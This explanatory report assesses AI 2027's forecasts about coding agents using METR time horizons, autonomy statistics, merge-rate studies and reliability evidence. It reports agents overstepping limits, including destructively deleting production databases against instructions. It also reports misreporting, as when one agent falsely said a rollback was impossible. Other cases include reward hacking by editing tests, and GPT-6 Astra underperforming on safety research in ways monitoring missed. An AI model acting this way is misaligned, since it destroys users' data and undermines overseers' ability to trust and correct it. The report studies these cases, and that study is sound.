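The prediction about Slack is "partly true" for 2026. Engineers at Anthropic, Stripe, Ramp and Spotify regularly gave agents work in Slack messages, and at least at Anthropic, this had become one large team's main way of assigning it. That group is too narrow to justify "true late". Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub log where each cloud task begins, so their records could change this mark. If one of them showed that a fifth of its customers' tasks came from chat, the mark should go up.

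Teams gets "not true" for both years. GitHub connected Copilot's agent to Teams in 2025, and Grok Build's shared agents work there too, but no company has published a figure or a detailed account of developers using either one that way. Anthropic launched Claude Tag only on Slack, and Slack Code works only in Slack. This mark is less certain than the ones for Slack because companies that use Teams are often large, older firms that seldom blog about their engineering, so some use may have gone unreported.

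## Measuring how much the agents did on their own

Whether agents made "substantial code changes on their own," as AI 2027 predicted, has to be measured separately from how developers assigned them tasks. A developer who assigns a task in Slack may spend the next hour answering the agent's questions, while another who types the same request into a terminal may leave the agent to work alone. Researchers and companies use four main measures of how much agents do on their own.

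The most direct measure of an agent's independence is how long it runs before a person steps in. Companies log this as the length of a turn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a run of agent activity between two human inputs. Turn length depends on speed as well as independence. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn, and half an hour spent waiting for a frozen command makes a turn longer without getting any work done.

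Another measure is how often users approve actions automatically. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but users can turn these requests off. Doing so shows trust in the individual steps, but some of these users still watch the screen and stop the agent when it goes wrong.

The number of lines or files changed is easy to count but is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. Renaming a function can change 200 files and take an agent a minute. A developer might spend two days tracing the wrong date on the Japanese billing page, then fix it by changing one line.

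The time horizon accounts for difficulty directly, measuring it by the time a skilled person would need. But because it comes from tests, it shows what agents could do alone and not what developers let them do.

### How a time horizon works

METR, the organisation behind the trial of experienced developers, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

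1. METR assembles a suite of software tasks that a program can score automatically. The 2026 suite had 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
3. The agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

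The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, or how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be about two doublings shorter than 8 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 2 hours. The same formula gives the agent's chances at other lengths:

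| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

For a developer who wants to hand over a job without checking on it, the 80% horizon, or a higher one, is the more useful figure. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has been wider for real models than in this example. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.57. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14.

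Part of that widening may come from the formula. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that a two-parameter curve cannot fit short and long tasks separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at short ones. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, but could not rule out anything from no increase to a 50% increase.

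People also tend to confuse an agent's horizon with its running time. A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learns which tasks the agent reliably completes can delegate them with some confidence, and will get more out of it than the 50% suggests.

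### METR's figures for 2025 and 2026

When AI 2027 came out, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein discusses in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%.

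| Date | Model | 50% horizon | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 3.5 hours on the enlarged suite |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | About 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged suite |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours, after a correction in March | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours |
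| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No robust figure | The model cheated in the tests |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | New suite with much longer tasks |

The figures for 2026 are much less certain than those for 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times people would need for those are more often guesses. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

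METR published a new version on 20 November, with far longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the work-week figure, citing The Information, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The models did much worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

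METR also warns that the people it times on the shorter tasks are new to each project, so a 2-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer 2 hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate. When METR had people judge the agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single agent. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make an individual horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 5 hours could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 11 hours, a range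 wide enough to change how one describes the agent.

### Why the authors found both 1.04 and 0.66

AI 2027's passage on coding agents contains no time horizon, but the forecasting model published alongside the scenario does. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of one curve and 0.66 times the pace of another.

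Both cases compare the same measured progress with different forecast curves. The first curve, called a central AI-2027-speed trajectory, came from running the April 2025 model many times and taking a central run from those in which AI became a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario requires. The second is the curve on the graph originally shared, which contained an error and climbed faster. Over the nine months from April to December 2025, a pace of 1.04 means that the horizon at the end of the year had reached the level that the central trajectory reached after about 9.4 months. The steeper curve had already passed that level after about 6 months.

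One reader of tdo's post took the graph to show an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, so the best agents would have had to improve nearly tenfold in under five months.

Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. The 1.04 measures how well the model behind the graph described the world, which the drawing error doesn't affect. But readers in 2025 saw the graph, and anyone who relied on it expected faster progress than they got.

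The 1.04 also comes from a part of the scale where a modest gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a good deal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon was still below 30 minutes.

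The match does not seem to have lasted through 2026. The central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. That estimate is crude, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 17 for the trajectory to be right.

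### What developers let the agents do

The best public data on real sessions come from Anthropic, which can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

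The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users gradually came to trust the agent with more, and that models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

The approval data fit that account. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A beginner who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, but someone using automatic approval has to watch for trouble and step in, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction.

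The agent's own pauses also limit its independence. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and over a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. Between August and December 2025, months that AI 2027 describes, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

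Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each human message set off around 10 actions by the agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan, such as which files to edit and which commands to run.

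By this measure, developers still directed agents but had largely stopped doing so step by step. The ability to work without step-by-step direction is what separates an agent from an assistant. The Claude Code figures in both studies come only from interactive sessions. A cloud agent that starts from a ticket and works until it has a pull request ready may never appear in them, and Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. These figures therefore understate the amount of unattended work by an unknown margin.

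### Longer tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the people's. Most of this work must happen without anybody watching closely, since one person cannot follow three or four agents at once. But running time includes failed and duplicated work, and many of the successes involved human help. In the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours.

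A follow-up in November gave success rates without any human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, concluded from the lower figure that agents struggle with core software engineering. That conclusion is too broad, because the figure covers only specialised code at one of the few companies that need it at such a scale.

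The table allows a rough comparison with METR. A logistic curve through the two March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes. The October curve crosses 50% at a little over 2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Agents inside OpenAI thus became much better at long tasks in seven months, while the length of task they could do dependably hardly changed. However, each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far outside their range.

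In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reached a similar result from the companies' own data. He compared the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tests in September. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also calculated that the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario's trajectory were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

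The size of those ratios is open to dispute. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, and some tasks that researchers give an agent may be impossible for anyone. Also, when a person steps in to save ten minutes, a task the agent would have finished alone counts as assisted. But these problems can hardly explain a factor of 100, and the direction of the ratios agrees with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier work. Developers in 2025 therefore had good reasons, beyond habit, to keep their agents on short turns.

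### Builds that ran for days or weeks

Some agents have nevertheless completed very large projects with almost no help. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR and Epoch AI released in April 2026, an agent has to rebuild an existing program so that the new version behaves identically. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 453*, the agent can run the original program and see a set of test cases, but it cannot see the source code. The benchmark has more than 20 programs to rebuild, including command-line utilities, interpreters and compression tools.

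Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. METR and Epoch guessed that the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The range is wide because little is known about how long people take to do work on this scale, but even the low end is about seven times as long as Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. On larger programs, results kept improving as the model got more computing power.

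In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran a larger experiment in which 16 copies of Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a compiler for the C programming language. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. Carlini did not direct the coding, but put a lot of work into the tests and the surrounding software. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same problem, Carlini changed the set-up so that they could check parts of their work against GCC, an established compiler. The finished compiler still needed GCC for one step and generated slower code than GCC did.

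A model can do weeks of work on gotree, yet months later agents inside OpenAI fail at half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks. Much of the reason is that gotree and the C compiler both came with a complete specification. The agent can find out anything the new gotree should do by running the original. C has a published standard, large test suites and several working compilers. On the billing page, by contrast, somebody has to decide whether old invoices should change as well, and only an accountant may know the answer.

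Tests also let an agent recover from its mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whom Clark quotes, argues that an agent with a good test suite can spend huge amounts of time using it to improve its work, so an occasional bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt tentatively put the horizon for such tasks at between a month and several years. The tests in an ordinary codebase cover only part of what matters, so an agent can pass them all with a change that the team would reject.

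These projects also start from an empty folder, so the agent doesn't have to fit its code into an existing codebase, and no customers depend on the program. The model may even have seen the original program in training, which MirrorCode acknowledges is possible for the simpler programs. The builds are good evidence that agents can keep a large piece of work coherent for a long time, but few developers have such well-defined work to give them.

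### What counts as substantial, and the marks

AI 2027 says the substantial changes that agents make "on their own" can save "hours or even days". An agent can only save hours on work that would have taken a person hours, so a fair minimum for a substantial change is 2 hours of a competent developer's work. "On their own" should mean that the agent gets from the request to a reviewable pull request without being told how to do the work. The agent may still ask what the person wants, and a person may review the result at the end.

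In mid-2025, employee-like coding agents were not common enough to match AI 2027's prediction. GPT-5, released in August, could do 2-hour tasks about half the time under clean conditions, but its success rate reached 80% only on tasks well under an hour long. Some agents, including Devin since 2024, made substantial changes on their own, but few developers could rely on one.

The claim is closer to true for the end of 2025, but it still fails. Opus 4.5 could complete half of the 5-hour tasks in METR's suite, but Claude Code users rarely gave it tasks that long. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish a 2-hour job in 24 minutes, and in the autumn only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long. At four turns a session, that is very roughly one session in 250. Counting cloud agents and jobs spread over several turns would raise that share, but probably not enough to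 make such work common.

For 2026 the mark is "partly true", close to "true late". Stripe's minions regularly turned a request into a reviewable pull request without help, though it is unclear how many of their changes were substantial. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of their 2-to-4-hour tasks unaided. But Stripe has unusually good tests, and OpenAI has the newest models and the people who built them. The broadest data, from Claude Code, end in April and show that people left the execution to the agent but came back every few minutes to steer it.

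The looser half of AI 2027's prediction, that coding AIs would "increasingly look like autonomous agents rather than mere assistants", deserves a separate mark of "true on time". By October 2025 at the latest, Claude was making most of the execution decisions in a typical session. Over the last months of that year, its longest turns got longer and Anthropic's own staff intervened less.

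## Measuring how often the agents' work was right

A coding agent can work alone for an hour and still produce a bad pull request. AI 2027 predicted that this would happen often, with agents that were impressive in theory and in hand-picked examples but unreliable in practice. No single failure rate can show whether the prediction was right, because the rate depends on which tasks people give the agents and who judges the results. Four kinds of evidence each answer part of the question.

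Merge rates come from hundreds of thousands of real pull requests, but they measure only whether somebody accepted the code. Expert review of code that has already passed its tests comes much closer to measuring whether the work is right, though experts are expensive and the samples are small. Incidents show how bad a failure can get and which safeguard would have stopped it. Tests for cheating measure how often an agent delivers work that only looks finished, which merge rates can easily count as a success.

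### Devin in January 2025

The best early trial of a coding agent by outsiders appeared three months before AI 2027. In *Thoughts on a Month with Devin*, Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI, a small research company, described 20 tasks they had given Devin. It succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three had no clear result.

Early in the trial, Devin had impressed the team by copying data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, but it did badly on harder and more varied work. In one case, the team asked it to put several applications on a single deployment at the hosting service Railway, which Railway did not allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up Railway features. The team also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, even among those that resembled the early successes.

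With three successes in only twenty tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even 38% would be poor for a product that cost $500 a month. The trial closely matches AI 2027's description, including the good first impression.

### What happened to the agents' pull requests

Most research on merge rates uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. It includes only pull requests with a recognisable trace of an agent, such as a bot account, a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a line that credits Claude as co-author. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the first version, which had 456,535 pull requests, about 90% of them from Codex. *AIDev* (2026) describes a later release with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Researchers usually study only repositories with more than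 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, to leave out practice projects.

Three studies report how often each tool's pull requests were merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from before August 2025. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 71,677, up to October 2025. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 from Python projects, up to November 2025, and excludes those still open.

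| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues (Python, closed only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 65% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 55% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 43% | 51% | 69% |
| All agents | 71% | 68% | 77% |

Codex leads in all three samples, but the order of the other four depends on the sample. Copilot's agent is last in two samples and third in the other, and Devin drops from 55% to 38% when the sample changes to closed pull requests in Python projects.

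Another explanation for Codex's lead is that developers can discard its bad attempts before anybody counts them. Its cloud version shows the developer the finished changes first, and the developer then decides whether to open a pull request. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request when it starts work, so its failures stay on the record. Yu and colleagues found a group of Copilot pull requests, mostly drafts with a single commit, of which projects merged only 13%.

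The overall rates are even less informative. Between the first two samples, the overall rate fell from 71% to 68% because Codex's share of the pull requests dropped from 65% to 50%. Codex's own rate stayed at 83%, and the combined rate for the other agents rose from 51% to 53%.

Merge rates also varied by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found rates of 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to automated checks, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to make software faster. All five tools did better on documentation than on bug fixes, so Codex's weight in the sample does not explain that difference. Developers also choose which tasks to give agents. In the Python projects, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly got repetitive, well-structured work. Developers who trust an agent more will give it harder tasks, so its merge rate can stay flat while it improves.

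### Merged in six minutes

A merge would be good evidence of quality if somebody had read the code carefully first. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 39.7% of all agent pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and that count includes bots. The merged ones that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

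Agents' pull requests were also merged quickly in a newer sample. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones in 391 Java repositories. The agents' changes were larger, with a median of 93 lines against 52, but their median time to merge was 0.6 hours against 9.7. Most of these repositories are small, with a median of three contributors, so the person who started the agent probably often merged its work too. Some of these people will have read the code before the pull request existed and others won't have read it at all, but GitHub's records don't distinguish between the two.

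Merge rates also depend on the project that receives the code. According to Russo, differences between repositories account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests wait, after adjusting for the agent and the size of the change.

But pull requests are often rejected for reasons other than faulty code. Ehsani and colleagues read 562 unmerged pull requests and found that in 228 of them no person had meaningfully engaged with the work. Another 142 duplicated existing work. Faults in the code, mostly failed tests, accounted for only 133. The merge rate misses some correct work and includes some faulty work, so nobody can convert it into a rate of correct work.

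### What became of the code after the merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) measured how often merged code needed a bug fix within 30 days. Human annotators and a language model judged which bug fixes to the same files repaired the earlier change. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 3.7% needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

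The difference is real but small, roughly one merge in 27 against one in 43. It also includes only faults that somebody noticed and fixed within a month. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from each group and found that the agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often.

Studies of how long agents' code survives before somebody changes it conflict more sharply. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly every method that found a difference. For Devin, the result depended on the method. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that people changed Devin's code sooner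 than human code, but only three did when they allowed for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in a repository at once. A single study of code survival, especially one about Devin, is weak evidence for either side.

All these methods depend on somebody noticing a fault. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, avoided this by running the code themselves. They chose 30 merged pull requests in which an agent said it had made software faster, and measured the speed before and after. Eighteen delivered the promised gain and three gave a smaller one. The other nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 30, 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small, and speed is harder to check than most properties of code, but projects had accepted all 30 changes.

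For example, in one merged fix from their wider set, Devin reported cutting a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer asked for a stricter test and another approved the change, and they merged it after 1.1 hours. Nobody reported repeating the measurement, so the merge isn't evidence that Devin's figure was right, though it may well have been.

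### Code that passes its tests

Most benchmarks use automated tests to judge an agent's work. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in AI 2027's footnote, has 500 tasks from open-source projects, and an agent solves one when its patch passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined how many of these passing patches the projects' maintainers would accept.

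METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who had written them. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers are evidently strict or inconsistent, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

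After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated grader.

Maintainers rejected some patches that worked because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code broke something else or did not solve the problem. Calling half of the patches wrong would therefore be too harsh. But the scores hardly changed when METR used a more lenient standard, under which a patch passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

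The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor or an agent in ordinary use can respond to comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. But the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' job easier. Benchmarks can also be too strict, because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, tests written for one fix may reject a valid alternative. That seems to have mattered little here. METR had maintainers look at patches that had failed the tests, and they found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 issues.

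This study is the best single piece of evidence on reliability in 2025. Experts judged the code without knowing who wrote it, the study included a human baseline, and the latest model tested was from September of that year. The results also fit AI 2027's contrast between looking good and being dependable, because the agents scored about twice as well with the automated grader as with the people who would have to maintain the code.

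### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it daily on X. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, and Replit lets people create and host software in a browser. On the ninth day, the app was under a code freeze, and Lemkin had told the agent several times to change nothing without permission.

The agent ran a database query that came back empty. Without asking, it then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

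The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Nothing in Replit's system stopped the agent from running a destructive command on live data, because the app used the same database for development and for real users. After the incident, Replit started to separate development and live databases automatically, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing the code.

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. By Crane's account, the agent hit a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched the project for the key this required and found one in an unrelated file. That key was meant for managing web addresses, but it also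 allowed deletions.

The volume held the production database. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so a single request deleted both in nine seconds. The newest separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

Opus 4.6 was far more capable than anything available to Lemkin, but it made the same kind of mistake by acting on a guess when it should have asked. A tired engineer with that key could have deleted the volume too. A key with fewer permissions, a confirmation step or a backup stored elsewhere would have prevented the loss or made it minor, whether an agent or a person sent the request. These cases are evidence about the agents and about how carelessly companies connected them to live systems.

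### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

People report disasters but seldom report sessions in which nothing happened, so the news doesn't show how often agents fail. Suppose one tool runs a million sessions a week and wipes a database in one of every 100,000, while another runs 1,000 and does so in one of every 100. Each causes ten disasters a week. The second is 1,000 times more dangerous per session, but a reader of the news would think the two equally dangerous.

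Larger collections have the same problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 user reports from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. The site states that the events are unverified. A language model sorted the reports and rated about 79% as causing negligible or minor harm, and 121, or 3.4%, as severe. These are shares of the complaints that people chose to post, so they cannot show how many jobs went wrong. The number of reports would also grow with the number of users, even if every agent became more reliable.

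The collection does show that social media had plenty of the stories AI 2027 predicted. The most common complaint, in 43% of the reports, is that an agent did more than it was asked, and 622 reports involve a destructive action.

### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking is when an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to make a failing test pass might edit the test instead of fixing the code. This can be worse than an obvious failure for the person relying on the result, because the work looks finished.

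It is hard to measure how often the agents' work was right, because reviewers can miss cheating, and so can the language models that often replace them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan made public on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

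| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers most of the gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, so one developer using a coding agent in late 2026 may have much more reason to check its work than another, depending on which agent they use.

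These rates don't apply directly to a developer's everyday work. The scenarios test for shortcuts, but many real jobs offer no tempting one. An agent can also score 0% for cheating and still get most of its work wrong. The rates also change with the test. In cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Vaid (2026) showed in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents copy cheats from one another, which gives developers who run several agents together another reason for caution.

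Agents can also do poor work without cheating or disclosing it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done this on some safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the difference, which was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Few developers will ever give an agent such a task, but the finding weakens the common assumption that an agent has done a job as well as it could if it is capable of the job and raises no objection.

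### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, has a stricter standard than passing tests. An agent gets the client's brief and files from a real project that a freelancer was paid to complete. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

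Software is only part of the index, which also covers other freelance work such as video, architecture, product design and audio. An agent that writes excellent code can fail because it can't see that a chair in its 3D model is floating above the floor. The 2.5% therefore understates how good the coding agents of 2025 were. The rise is still informative about 2026, because work that only appears complete is much less likely to pass when judged by a client's standard. The best model fell short of that standard on nearly six projects in ten.

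### The marks, and whether the agents beat expectations

AI 2027's claim that agents would be unreliable is rated "true on time" for 2025 because they failed often enough that a sensible team would check their work. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests, and Replit's agent had shown the danger of giving an agent access to live data without safeguards. AI 2027 was also right that agents would be impressive in selected examples, since benchmark scores were much more favorable than expert reviews.

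The claim also held throughout 2026, though by a smaller margin. By the autumn the most careful models rarely cheated, and agents could finish far longer tasks than a year earlier. But agents inside OpenAI still failed at more than half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks they tried without help, and Stripe, whose tests are among the most thorough, still had people review every pull request from its minions. No published evidence supports merging agents' work unread as a general practice, even though many projects appear to do it.

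Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that coding agents had possibly been slightly more reliable in 2025 than they expected. They never wrote down an expected failure rate, so nobody can test this properly, but two findings support their view. The agents' merged code needed repair only slightly more often than human code, which fits poorly with the summer of comically botched tasks that AI 2027 described. Half of the agents' test-passing patches were also acceptable on a first attempt, a much higher success rate than Devin's three in 20, even allowing for easier tasks.

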